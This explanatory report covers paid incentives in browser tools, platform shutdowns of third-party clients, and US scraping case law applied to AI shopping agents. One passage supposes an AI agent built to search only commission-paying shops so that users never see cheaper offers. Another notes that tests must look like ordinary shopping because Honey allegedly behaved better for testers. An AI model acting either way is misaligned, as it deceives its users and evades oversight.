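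Shoppers in the UK have done worse. In June 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed their suit against PayPal without leave to amend. He found that they had received some benefit from their purchases and had not shown a link between their own losses and the commissions they wanted to recover, according to *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026). They have appealed, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026). Another consumer case, *White v. PayPal*, was still before Pitts in June. In March he had refused to send a consumer class action over Honey to arbitration and let most of it proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026).

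The creators are ahead, probably because they can point to a missing commission, while shoppers have to show that a better coupon existed and that Honey left it out.

Honey has also faced consequences outside court. PPC Land reports that its Chrome users fell from more than 20 million to 14 million by July 2025, and that three affiliate networks penalised it in January 2026. One of them, Rakuten, expelled Honey but had readmitted it by May. Affiliate networks earn money from the same companies they police, which may explain why the penalties didn't last.

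Google changed its extension rules in 2025 so that an extension can't claim a commission without giving the user some benefit. According to MegaLag, Honey responded by offering cashback at nearly all its partner shops, often at rates between 0.1% and 1%. On the $30 kettle, that would be 3 to 30 cents.

### Avast's data sales

Avast's download page encouraged people to "shield your privacy", The Record reported. Meanwhile, its subsidiary Jumpshot sold browsing data to more than 100 other companies, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under one contract, the advertising group Omnicom would get an "All Clicks Feed" covering half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries. The FTC alleged that the contract also let Omnicom combine the feed with data brokers' records on individuals.

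Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The final order, which the FTC approved in June 2024, requires Avast to delete the data Jumpshot received and any algorithms built from it. Avast must also notify the people affected and get consent before selling browsing data from other companies' products for advertising. Selling the data didn't make the antivirus software work worse, so users had little chance of noticing.

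### What it costs to take no money

uBlock Origin has no allowlist for paying advertisers because it has no income at all. Its uBlock Origin privacy policy rules out donations and every other form of financing, as well as any data collection. Its developer, Raymond Hill, explained on the uBlock Origin wiki that he expected donations to make the project dependent on outside money and leave its purpose "vulnerable to other agendas". He avoided anything that needed funding, including a dedicated home page and a forum.

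Refusing donations makes an ad blocker's upkeep depend on goodwill. In *Why don't you accept donations?*, Hill (2015) wrote that he wanted to be free to move on if he got tired of the work. He also depends on the unpaid volunteers behind the filter lists, which he called "everything", and they have no obligation to continue either.

It is harder to judge how much reach a blocker loses by refusing advertisers' money. Eyeo accepts that money and has partnerships that put its technology on millions of devices. uBlock Origin refuses it and had no such deals, but still attracted tens of millions of Chrome users before Google removed it under Manifest V3. Money alone wouldn't have exempted uBlock Origin from Google's new rules, but it does pay for lawyers, and Eyeo has spent more than a decade defending ad blocking in German courts. uBlock Origin has probably benefited from the resulting rulings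 too.

### Who pays, and who can check

| | Who pays | Default | Can users inspect the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | Large advertisers, ad companies and publishers | Lets approved ads through | Mostly: the lists are public, but what each company pays is not |
| Honey | Shops, through commissions | Allegedly claimed the commission whenever a shopper clicked its pop-up | No: Honey held key rules on its servers, though an investigator found some of them |
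| Avast | Software customers and buyers of browsing data | Allegedly sold data without consent | No |
| uBlock Origin | Nobody | Blocks ads, with no paid exceptions | Yes, and they can change them |

Adblock Plus is the mildest of the three that took money from the other side. It still blocks most ads, and its users can see the ones it lets through and turn them off. Its allowlist is also public, and Roongta and colleagues used it to choose half the websites in their study. Honey and Avast were allegedly able to go much further because their users couldn't see what was happening.

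An AI agent that recommends one kettle is more like Honey in this respect. Suppose one shop sells the kettle for $30 and pays no commission, while another sells it for $31 and pays 8%. The agent's maker earns nothing if the agent picks the first shop and $2.48 if it picks the second. Without programming the agent to lie, the maker could have it search only the shops that pay, and the user would never see the cheaper offer. Agents funded by commissions or ads will probably come to favor the companies that pay, unless someone outside the agent's maker can check what the agents leave out.

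Four cases can't show how often this happens, though. Honey and Avast are well known because of their scandals, and other software may have taken money in similar ways without harming its users. The evidence against Honey is also mostly allegations.

uBlock Origin runs on the user's own computer, so each new user costs Hill almost nothing. His approach is hard to copy for an agent that relies on a large model in a data centre, because every use costs money. If users paid for their agents directly, developers would need less money from shops, but the temptation to take it would remain. Avast had paying customers and still sold browsing data.

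Agents may be easier to test than browser extensions. A researcher can give an agent the same shopping task a thousand times, change which shops pay commissions, and see whether its recommendations change. But Honey allegedly behaved better for users who looked like testers, so the test purchases would have to look like ordinary shopping.

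## What happened to third-party clients when platforms closed their APIs?

A third-party client is an outside developer's app for using a platform. Tweetbot and Twitterrific were clients for Twitter, and Apollo was one for Reddit. People chose them partly for the same reasons they install ad blockers, such as a cleaner screen and fewer ads. But an ad blocker works on a page the site has already sent, while a client can't show anything new unless the platform's servers send it data. Twitter cut off the clients' access to that data, and Reddit set a price for access that Apollo's developer couldn't pay.

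### What a client needs from a platform

The developer registers the app with the platform and receives a key that identifies the app. When a user signs in, the platform issues the app a token, as it would for an agent. The app can then request, for example, the newest posts in a community, and the API returns them as plain data for the app to arrange on the screen. That data doesn't have to include the platform's ads.

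If the platform revokes the key, every copy of the app stops working. If it caps the number of tokens, the app can't gain users beyond that cap. Rate limits restrict how many requests an app can make in a given time, and per-request fees can make a popular app too expensive to run. The platform can also change its terms of use without asking developers.

### Twitter's clients

Twitter relied heavily on outside apps at first. In *Twitterrific*, his company's farewell to its app of that name, Heber (2023) recalls that the app was the first Twitter client on both computers and phones. It appeared in 2007, before Twitter had its own iPhone app. When Twitter later wanted an official client, it bought another outside app, Tweetie.

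By March 2011 Twitter no longer wanted other developers' apps to compete with its own. Developers had been asking whether they should build apps that reproduced the mainstream Twitter experience, and Sarver (2011) replied on the company's behalf in *consistency and ecosystem opportunities* that "the answer is no." He said that inconsistent apps confused people and that 90% of active users already used an official app at least monthly. One developer responded by asking how many of those users relied on an official app as their main way of reading Twitter.

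The following year, Twitter (2012) announced that a client would need permission to have more than 100,000 user tokens. A client that was already larger could only double its user count. Most other kinds of app could have a million tokens before they had to negotiate. Twitter wanted more tools for businesses and for analysing tweets, and fewer consumer apps for reading and posting them.

A client that became popular could reach the cap and be unable to add users. Adweek's *And So It Begins... Tweetro 'Completely Crippled' By Twitter* reported that this had happened to Tweetro. A developer who charged a single price per download would then have no new customers to pay for the updates that existing ones still expected.

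Relations later improved, and in 2021 Twitter removed the wording that discouraged clients. On 12 January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other clients without warning. Five days later it said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", but did not say which ones. Two days after that, it added a clause to its developer agreement that banned substitutes for its own apps. Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* (2023) found no other substantive change in the 5,000-word document.

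The claim about old rules had some basis, because Twitter had discouraged clients for years. But the earlier wording had never prohibited them, and The Iconfactory (2023), which made Twitterrific, said it had respected the published rules for 16 years. Enforcement was also uneven. Another client, Fenix, lost access on Android while its iPhone version kept working, and its developer didn't know whether to keep selling it.

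The Iconfactory had to absorb the cost of Twitter's decision. Heber asked subscribers not to request refunds, because the money would come from his small company, not from Twitter or Apple.

### Reddit's price

In April 2023 Reddit announced it would charge heavy users of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said AI companies were training models on Reddit's conversations and Reddit didn't need to give "all of that value" away (Fortune, 2023). In May, Selig, the developer of the third-party client Apollo, emailed Huffman to ask whether Reddit's plans had room for apps like his (Selig, 2023). According to 9to5Mac, Reddit had assured him that the price would be "reasonable and based in reality".

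The price was $12,000 for 50 million requests, and Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month.

1. 7 billion ÷ 50 million = 140 blocks of requests a month.
2. 140 × $12,000 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.
3. $12,000 ÷ 50 million = $0.00024 per request.
4. The average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, or 10,320 in a 30-day month, which would cost $2.48.

In a post that 512 Pixels quotes, Selig rounded the last figure to $2.50 and said it was more than double what his subscription cost. He would lose money every month even if he dropped everyone who used Apollo for free. He also compared Reddit's price with Twitter's, which was $42,000 for 50 million tweets. The comparison is loose, because one request to Reddit can return many posts.

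Reddit had changed its view of what the access was worth, but Apollo hadn't been misusing it while it was free. In a call that Selig published, Reddit's representative told him that the company had "absolutely sanctioned" his use and that he had broken no rules.

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, and many of them relied on outside apps. On 12 June 2023, thousands of communities went private for 48 hours to press Reddit to reverse the fees, Michigan Public (2023) reported. More than 8,000 took part at the peak. Reddit answered that 98% of apps would still have free access and that moderators took 93% of their actions on Reddit's own site and apps, according to Fortune (2023). The 98% figure isn't very informative because it counts apps rather than users, so an app nobody uses counts as much as Apollo.

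As concessions, Reddit kept API access free for moderation tools and bots, and for some non-commercial apps that "address accessibility needs", in the words of a Reddit statement quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Exempt Accessibility-Focused Apps From Its Unpopular API Pricing Changes*. The accessibility exemption saved RedReader, Dystopia and Luna. Reddit kept the fees for other apps, Apollo closed on 30 June, and by August fewer than 1,800 communities were still private or restricted.

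Some commercial clients found a way to continue by charging users monthly. The Verge reported that MultiTab would charge $2.99 a month and that Infinity's developer expected to charge about $3. At Apollo's rate of use, $2.99 would leave 51 cents per user after Reddit's fee, before the app store took its share. Reddit's price therefore ruled out free clients with many users, but not all clients. Apollo had only about a month to change its business model.

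### Reddit closes the rest

The concessions are now ending. In August 2026 Reddit said that it would "continue to support limited public API access". At the end of September it announced that this access would end in March 2027, except for partners with written agreements (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). It stopped taking new requests for access on 31 October.

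Developers can move their apps to Reddit's own Developer Platform, where Reddit hosts them and decides what they can do. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the time of the announcement. Reddit offered $1,000 to each eligible app from a $1 million fund, which is enough for about 7% of those registered.

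Not everyone who wants a written agreement can get one. GummySearch (2025), which used Reddit's API to study what people discuss there, announced its closure after it and Reddit failed to agree on a commercial licence. Lane (2026), in *Reddit Closed Its API*, describes trying to get a key just for read-only searches of a few developer communities, with AI agents in mind.

For an agent, permission matters more than price. If an agent made 50 requests to find out what Reddit users think of a particular kettle, they would cost 1.2 cents at the 2023 price. Apollo's bill was so large because hundreds of thousands of people read Reddit through it all day. An agent that looks something up occasionally could easily afford the fee, but from March it will need an agreement with Reddit or a place on Reddit's platform.

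### Beeper Mini

Apple's iMessage works on Apple devices and has no public API for outside clients, so Beeper tried to do without one. Its earlier app had passed messages through a Mac, but Beeper Mini, released for Android in December 2023, connected directly to Apple's servers, according to 9to5Google's *Apple confirms that it shut down Beeper Mini’s iMessage for Android* (2023).

Beeper Mini worked for a few days. Apple then said that it had blocked "techniques that exploit fake credentials" (Gurman, *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*, 2023). In its full statement, Apple warned that the techniques could expose metadata (such as who is messaging whom) and enable spam and phishing (MacRumors, *Apple Confirms It Shut Down iMessage for Android App Beeper Mini*, 2023). Beeper's chief executive, Eric Migicovsky, asked why Apple, if it cared about its customers' privacy, would stop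 them from exchanging encrypted messages with Android users and leave them with unencrypted SMS.

Beeper got the app working again, but users now had to sign in with an Apple ID instead of just a phone number. Android Central's *Beeper Mini is down for some after Apple vowed to protect iMessage* reported that Beeper suspended its $2 monthly fee and that some users then lost service again. Before the end of December, Beeper announced that it would stop trying to keep up with Apple.

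This resembles the contest between YouTube and ad blockers, except that Apple had a much stronger position. Apple had no key to revoke, but Beeper's users could connect only if Apple's servers accepted their devices. Whenever Apple changed what its servers accepted, those users could lose the service until Beeper found another way to connect.

### Do the platforms' reasons hold up?

Lost advertising best explains why platforms restricted clients, although the companies didn't always mention it. Many people liked third-party Twitter clients because they had no ads, and the 2012 cap applied to the apps that competed most directly with Twitter's own. Twitter could presumably have taken the milder step of sending ads through the API and requiring clients to show them. It already required clients to display tweets in a particular way and could revoke the key of any that didn't.

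Reddit has been more open about money. According to *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* (Downes, 2026), Huffman said on an October 2026 earnings call that Reddit would become a mostly logged-in site because logged-in users see better-targeted ads, are harder to scrape and already bring in more than 80% of revenue. A client like Apollo doesn't fit that plan, because its users can log in without seeing Reddit's ads.

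Reddit's posts are valuable for AI training, and Reddit has since sold access to Google and OpenAI, as The Verge's *Reddit escalates its fight against AI bots* notes. That is a good reason to charge AI companies, but Apollo showed posts to people. Reddit could distinguish between kinds of app, since it exempted accessibility apps. A scraper could have posed as a client to get a cheaper rate, but Reddit could have reduced that risk by limiting how many requests each user's token allowed.

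On 13 November 2026, Reddit ended its feeds in RSS, a standard format that lets people follow new posts in a feed reader. It said that scrapers were abusing the feeds. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) includes a post by the developer Jeff Johnson, who asked why Reddit didn't tighten the rate limits it had already placed on them. Scraping is a real problem, and strict limits might not stop someone who spreads requests over thousands of addresses, but ending the feeds also sends readers back to pages with ads.

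Reddit has some reason to worry about its income. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) reports that Reddit's revenue grew 53% to $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, but its shares fell 29% in one day after it warned that Google's AI answers were sending it fewer visitors. Agents that act in their users' interests would also reduce its ad views, so Reddit has as much reason to block them as it has to block scrapers.

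Security was a weak reason for Twitter to block clients and a better one for Apple. Musk said that charging for the API would reduce automated spam, but Twitterrific was an app for people to read and write tweets. Twitter could also deal with bad apps individually, and Sarver wrote in 2011 that it was revoking hundreds of keys and apps a week. Apple had a more serious problem, because a spammer could use the same fake credentials as Beeper. But Apple's statement described risks, not incidents, and blocking Beeper sent conversations between iPhones and Android phones back to SMS, which is less secure. Apple could have fixed both problems by offering a secure official connection, but that would have given people one less reason to buy an iPhone.

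### Why email clients survive

People have used third-party email programs for decades. Thunderbird, for example, can read mail from Gmail and from a small company's own server. It relies on SMTP, which carries messages between providers, and IMAP, which lets a program read a mailbox. Both are published standards that no single company controls.

SMTP is safer than IMAP. Google would hurt its own service by dropping SMTP, because Gmail's users could no longer exchange mail with people at other providers. A provider could drop IMAP and still exchange mail with everyone, and some encrypted services don't offer it. Google and Microsoft also steer outside programs towards signing in with tokens that they issue, much as Twitter did, so they could obstruct a particular client. The main restraint is that unhappy customers can move to another provider and still write to the same people, despite the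 nuisance of changing address, whereas people who left Twitter lost their contacts there.

A published standard doesn't protect third-party clients by itself. RSS is as open as email, but Reddit could still switch off its RSS feeds because nothing else on Reddit depended on them.

9to5Mac's *Tapbots readies ‘Ivory’ client for Mastodon as Tweetbot era unceremoniously ends* reports that Tweetbot's makers moved to Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers that share a protocol. One server can refuse their new app, but it can't shut the app out of the whole network. However, Mastodon has a much smaller audience than Twitter.

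### Which clients lasted

Apollo and Twitterrific were popular and followed the rules, but both shut down, and no other client here survived on a closed platform for either reason. The clients that lasted on Reddit after 2023 either had subscribers who could cover the fee or served people whom Reddit didn't want to be seen excluding. Both kinds still depended on Reddit's permission, and the 2026 announcement shows how quickly its assurances can lapse.

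Third-party tools also fared better if they didn't replace the platform's own app. In 2012 Twitter welcomed business tools but restricted clients, and Reddit left moderation bots alone because they did unpaid work for it. A shopping agent is more like a client, since it replaces the store's search page and the ads on it. But it also brings the store sales, which Apollo never did for Reddit, so a store has more to lose by refusing it than Reddit did. Even so, the store can weigh those sales against its ad income and change its mind later, unless a law requires it to admit agents, as open banking rules require banks to admit outside apps.

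## What did the scraping lawsuits decide?

A platform that can't block software by revoking its key, as Twitter did, can still sue. Scraping means automatically collecting data from pages made for human readers, and platforms have been suing over it for more than 20 years. Most of the rulings predate AI agents, but agents raise the same issues. An agent shopping for a kettle may read public pages, log in to its user's account, and run into a barrier meant to stop bots. US courts have treated these three situations quite differently.

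### Five claims a platform can bring

- **Unauthorized access.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, and obtains information by doing so. A company that sues under this part of the law usually has to show at least $5,000 of losses within a year.
- **Breach of contract.** The platform has to show that the defendant accepted its terms of service, broke them and caused harm.
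- **Trespass to chattels.** This is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case a server. In California, the platform has to show that the software damaged the server or impaired how it works.
- **Copyright infringement.** The platform has to own the copyright in something that the defendant copied. Facts such as prices have no copyright, and users generally keep the copyright in what they post.
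- **Bypassing technical protection.** Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools for doing so. The measure has to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act.

The CFAA is the most threatening of these to a developer because violating it can also be a crime. Congress passed its forerunner in 1984, partly in response to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to EFF, a House committee called the film realistic. Much of the later litigation has been about whether a law against breaking into computers also covers software that opens web pages.

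### Ticketmaster's bots

RMG Technologies supplied ticket brokers with software that searched Ticketmaster's site, got past its CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and bought tickets in bulk. In October 2007 a federal judge in California ordered RMG to stop while Ticketmaster's lawsuit continued. She thought Ticketmaster would probably win on its contract, copyright and DMCA claims. The CFAA claim didn't support the order because Ticketmaster hadn't shown $5,000 of losses.

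The copyright reasoning was the broadest. A computer copies every page it displays into its memory. Ticketmaster's terms prohibited automated tools, so the judge considered the copies made by RMG's software unlicensed. By that logic, an AI agent could infringe copyright just by loading a page on a site that bans agents.

A 2010 ruling on Glider, a bot that played the game World of Warcraft for its users, weakened this argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that players who broke the game's rule against bots had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright. Glider's maker still lost under the DMCA because Glider evaded the game's bot detector.

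It is also unclear who was using RMG's software. In comments in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says he believes the brokers ran it themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. If he is right, the court held a toolmaker responsible for what its customers did with the tool.

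### Power Ventures and the limits of consent

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status update on that user's Facebook profile. Facebook's system then sent invitations, including more than 60,000 emails in total.

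On 1 December, Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter. It also tried to get Power to join its official developer programme and blocked Power's internet address. Power switched addresses and continued until late January.

Power's users had agreed to all of this, so the court had to decide whether their permission was enough. Its reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016) went as follows:

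1. Before the letter, Power could reasonably think that its users' consent allowed it onto Facebook's computers. The court compared this to letting a friend log in to your email account.
2. The letter expressly withdrew any permission from Facebook.
3. Power knew this. Its chief executive wrote in an email that it should prepare for Facebook to block it, and that the fight would bring "huge attention".
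4. The users couldn't restore the permission that Facebook had withdrawn, so from then on Power was accessing Facebook's computers without authorization.

The court explained the last step with an analogy. Someone borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box, but the bank bans him for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission isn't enough to let him back in, because he needs the bank's too.

The ruling didn't require Facebook to have as good a reason for excluding Power as a bank has for excluding people with shotguns, or any reason at all. Facebook did have a fair complaint, since the invitations went to people who hadn't asked for them. But the same rule would apply to a tool that only showed users their own messages without ads.

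The court held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Getting around an IP address block doesn't either, because a blocked visitor might not know about the block or might think it was meant for a housemate. The letter mattered because it was addressed to Power and its meaning was unmistakable. Facebook met the $5,000 loss threshold because the time its employees spent investigating was worth more than that.

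The court threw out an award of about $3 million and told the lower court to count only the damage after the letter, which came to about $80,000. Power had closed in 2011, but the court also held its chief executive personally liable.

The lesson for agent makers is that a platform can end their permission to access it with one letter, whatever its customers want. This probably matters most for agents that run on the maker's servers, since Facebook was trying to block requests from Power's IP address. McCarthy reports that in August 2026 the same court distinguished Comet from Power because the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

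### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but the search broke his department's rules. The court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into that database whatever his motive.

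The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. Someone who may enter doesn't become a hacker by using the information in a forbidden way. Otherwise, the court noted, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be committing a crime.

In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. A password is clearly a gate, but a cease-and-desist letter is harder to classify, so the decision left the Power Ventures ruling in place.

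The Ninth Circuit applied the gates test to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, and hiQ sued for the right to continue. hiQ won an order protecting its access, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in April 2022.

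The court reasoned that a page open to anyone requires no permission, so LinkedIn's letter had none to withdraw. It distinguished the case of Power Ventures, which had collected data from behind Facebook's login. The court also worried that letting companies decide who may collect public data "risks the possible creation of information monopolies". *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes this passage in support of journalists and researchers who scrape.

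In this preliminary ruling, the court found that hiQ had raised serious enough questions about the CFAA to keep the order in place, but it did not finally decide the claim.

### LinkedIn wins on contract

hiQ's victory over the CFAA didn't save it. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited scraping and fake accounts, and hiQ had accepted that agreement. In November 2022 the district court found that hiQ had breached it by scraping the site, and also through contractors who had set up fake accounts. The judge left open whether LinkedIn had waited too long to object.

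hiQ settled the following month. It accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping LinkedIn and destroy the data and code it had built from the profiles. By then it was no longer really in business.

hiQ shows that a company can win the argument about hacking and still lose the case, though people often cite it as the case that made scraping legal. The dispute lasted more than five years, which a company of LinkedIn's size could afford far more easily than a start-up. A developer of shopping agents might find the contract ruling in hiQ more worrying than Power Ventures, because a platform can sue for breach of contract even if it hasn't put its data behind a password or sent a cease-and-desist letter.

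### Who has accepted the terms?

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, which gives some scrapers a way out.

BrandTotal, an advertising-research firm, paid people to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and other sites. Like Power's users, these people had consented. In 2022 a federal judge found that BrandTotal had breached Facebook's terms against automated collection. He also found that BrandTotal had violated the CFAA by using fake or purchased accounts to get behind the login, but he found no violation in a later version of the extension, which recorded only what Facebook had already sent to the user's browser. BrandTotal settled that year and accepted a permanent ban.

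An agent that summarises the page on its user's screen resembles that later extension. An agent that opens new pages and presses buttons does more, because each click sends the platform a new request.

Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, did better in two cases in 2024. Meta sued it for scraping Facebook and Instagram. In January a judge ruled for Bright Data, because Meta's terms governed people's use of their accounts and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta dropped the case the next month. The same judge had ruled against hiQ, and the two rulings differed largely because the platforms' terms covered different things. A platform can change what its terms cover by rewriting them.

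X, formerly Twitter, lost in May 2024 for a different reason. The judge dismissed its trespass claim because X hadn't plausibly alleged that Bright Data impaired its servers. He also dismissed its contract claim over the scraping and sale of public posts. X doesn't own those posts, and he thought X was using its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress designed. He allowed X to ask for permission to revise its complaint.

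This reasoning is hard to reconcile with LinkedIn's win on its contract claim, because LinkedIn didn't own its users' profiles either. Both rulings come from district courts, which don't bind each other, so a developer can't be sure which approach the next judge will take.

European law is more favorable to contract claims. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared the prices of low-cost flights, using data from Ryanair's site, and charged a commission on bookings. Visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited commercial scraping before they could search Ryanair's site. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation argued that the EU's database directive gives lawful users of a database certain rights that no contract can remove. The EU's Court of Justice held that those rights apply only to databases the directive protects. If Ryanair's flight data fell outside the directive,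 Ryanair could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

Oddly, the owner of a database too ordinary to qualify for legal protection can impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one. A shop in Europe may therefore still be able to stop a price-comparison agent from using its data, even if the shop has no exclusive right to that data.

### The tool that never reached a ruling

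In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action against Louis Barclay, a British developer, over his browser extension Unfollow Everything. The extension emptied a user's news feed by automatically unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages, which Facebook let people do by hand, one at a time. Barclay withdrew it, and Facebook banned him.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a similar tool called Unfollow Everything 2.0. In May 2024 he asked a federal court in California to declare in advance that releasing it would be legal. His main argument relied on Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A less familiar part of that law protects people who supply the technical means to restrict access to material that users find objectionable, and Zuckerman argued that an unwanted news feed counts as such material.

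Meta replied that the case was premature, and in November 2024 the judge agreed. She couldn't assess how the tool would work because Zuckerman hadn't built it. She left him free to sue again.

Under that ruling, small developers can't find out whether a tool is legal until they have built it, and by then they may face a lawsuit from a much larger company. Zuckerman's argument would also fit AI agents that hide ads or unwanted posts, but it remains untested.

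### Reddit, Google and SerpApi

Platforms have recently turned to the DMCA, which doesn't require the scraper to have accepted any terms. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Google tries to stop this with SearchGuard, which it launched in January 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), SearchGuard sends a small program to a browser it doesn't recognise and checks the reply. An ordinary browser replies without its user noticing, but most bots fail. SerpApi allegedly disguised its bots as people, solved the challenge once and shared the resulting pass with other machines.

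Reddit sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity in New York in October 2025. Perplexity had allegedly used SerpApi to get Reddit posts from Google's results. Reddit (2025) alleged that the scrapers had accessed almost three billion result pages in two weeks. Google sued SerpApi in California that December.

The two judges ruled within two weeks of each other in July 2026 and reached different results. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled against Google. She permanently dismissed its claims over results that contain no copyrighted material, because the DMCA doesn't apply to them. She also dismissed its claims over licensed pictures in the information boxes beside its results, because Google hadn't shown that the pictures' owners had authorized SearchGuard, but she let Google try again on those.

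Most of Reddit's DMCA claims survived. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains how the judge went through the elements:

- **A copyrighted work.** Some excerpts from Reddit posts were plausibly creative enough, because they ran to several sentences.
- **Control over access.** SerpApi argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access to pages that any person can read. The judge compared it to a door with facial recognition, which opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors.
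- **The owner's authority.** Reddit described terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorized access. Google, in its own case, had only mentioned that it had licences.
- **Bypassing.** SerpApi allegedly used proxies and fake user-agent strings. The judge thought Perplexity could be directly liable too, because it allegedly ran the queries itself.

Google then revised its complaint and cited its Reddit licence, two other licensing deals and its own privacy policy as proof of permission. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google therefore got no help in California from the same licence that helped Reddit in New York. The two complaints described the licence differently, but an appeals court may have to settle how much permission a platform needs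 from copyright owners.

Google had until 30 November to file a third version of its complaint, or the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that even if the case ended, the ruling wouldn't make scraping legal. The judge also accepted several of Google's arguments, including that faking a browser, rotating internet addresses and solving CAPTCHAs can all count as bypassing, and that a platform can sue without owning the copyright.

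Critics object that Reddit is enforcing rights it doesn't have. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, notes that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit. The New York judge partly answered these objections, pointing out that Reddit wrote tens of thousands of the posts itself, that its user agreement gives it rights in the rest, and that the DMCA lets anyone injured by a violation sue. Reddit also argued that scraping undermines users' ability to delete their posts, which matters to someone who regrets posting about an addiction or a miscarriage.

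SerpApi calculated that it could owe $7.06 trillion in damages, based on the $200 minimum per act and Google's count of SerpApi's queries. That implies about 35 billion acts. SerpApi's annual revenue is a few million dollars. A court is unlikely to award anything close to $7.06 trillion, but a small developer facing such a claim would have good reason to settle.

AI agents could face the same claim. If a shop's bot detector guards pages with copyrighted photos and reviews, an agent that poses as a person to get past it may be breaking the DMCA, even though its user could open the same page by hand. The shop would still have to show that it owned some of that material or had the owners' authority to guard it. A request to stay out isn't enough to support the claim. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to avoid certain pages, but the file can't stop them. In December 2025 another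 New York judge dismissed a DMCA claim against OpenAI that relied on robots.txt, Search Engine Journal reported.

### Which claims have worked

Many of these rulings came early in a case, so a claim listed as "worked" in the table may only have survived a motion to dismiss or supported a temporary order.

| Type of access | Claims that have worked | Claims that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Public page | Contract, against a company that had accepted the terms (hiQ). EU law also leaves room for contract claims (Ryanair) | CFAA, in a preliminary ruling (hiQ). Contract, against a scraper that wasn't logged in (Meta v. Bright Data). Contract and trespass (X v. Bright Data) |
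| Logged-in account | CFAA, after a cease-and-desist letter (Power Ventures) or with fake accounts (BrandTotal). Contract (BrandTotal) | CFAA, against someone who misused a valid login (Van Buren) or an extension that recorded pages already sent to the user (BrandTotal) |
| Technical barrier | DMCA, contract and copyright, in a temporary order (Ticketmaster). DMCA, past a motion to dismiss (Reddit v. SerpApi) | DMCA, where the results had no copyright or the platform hadn't shown the owners' permission (Google v. SerpApi), or where the barrier was only robots.txt (OpenAI) |

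## What has Amazon v. Perplexity decided about AI agents?

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first US appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, to an AI agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that when Perplexity's Comet browser shops on Amazon, the person using Comet is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably isn't violating the CFAA. It left other kinds of claims open, and Amazon has since turned to contract law.

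### From requests to a lawsuit

The dispute began before Perplexity released Comet. In November 2024, Amazon objected to a feature that placed orders through Perplexity's own Amazon accounts. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled on terms.

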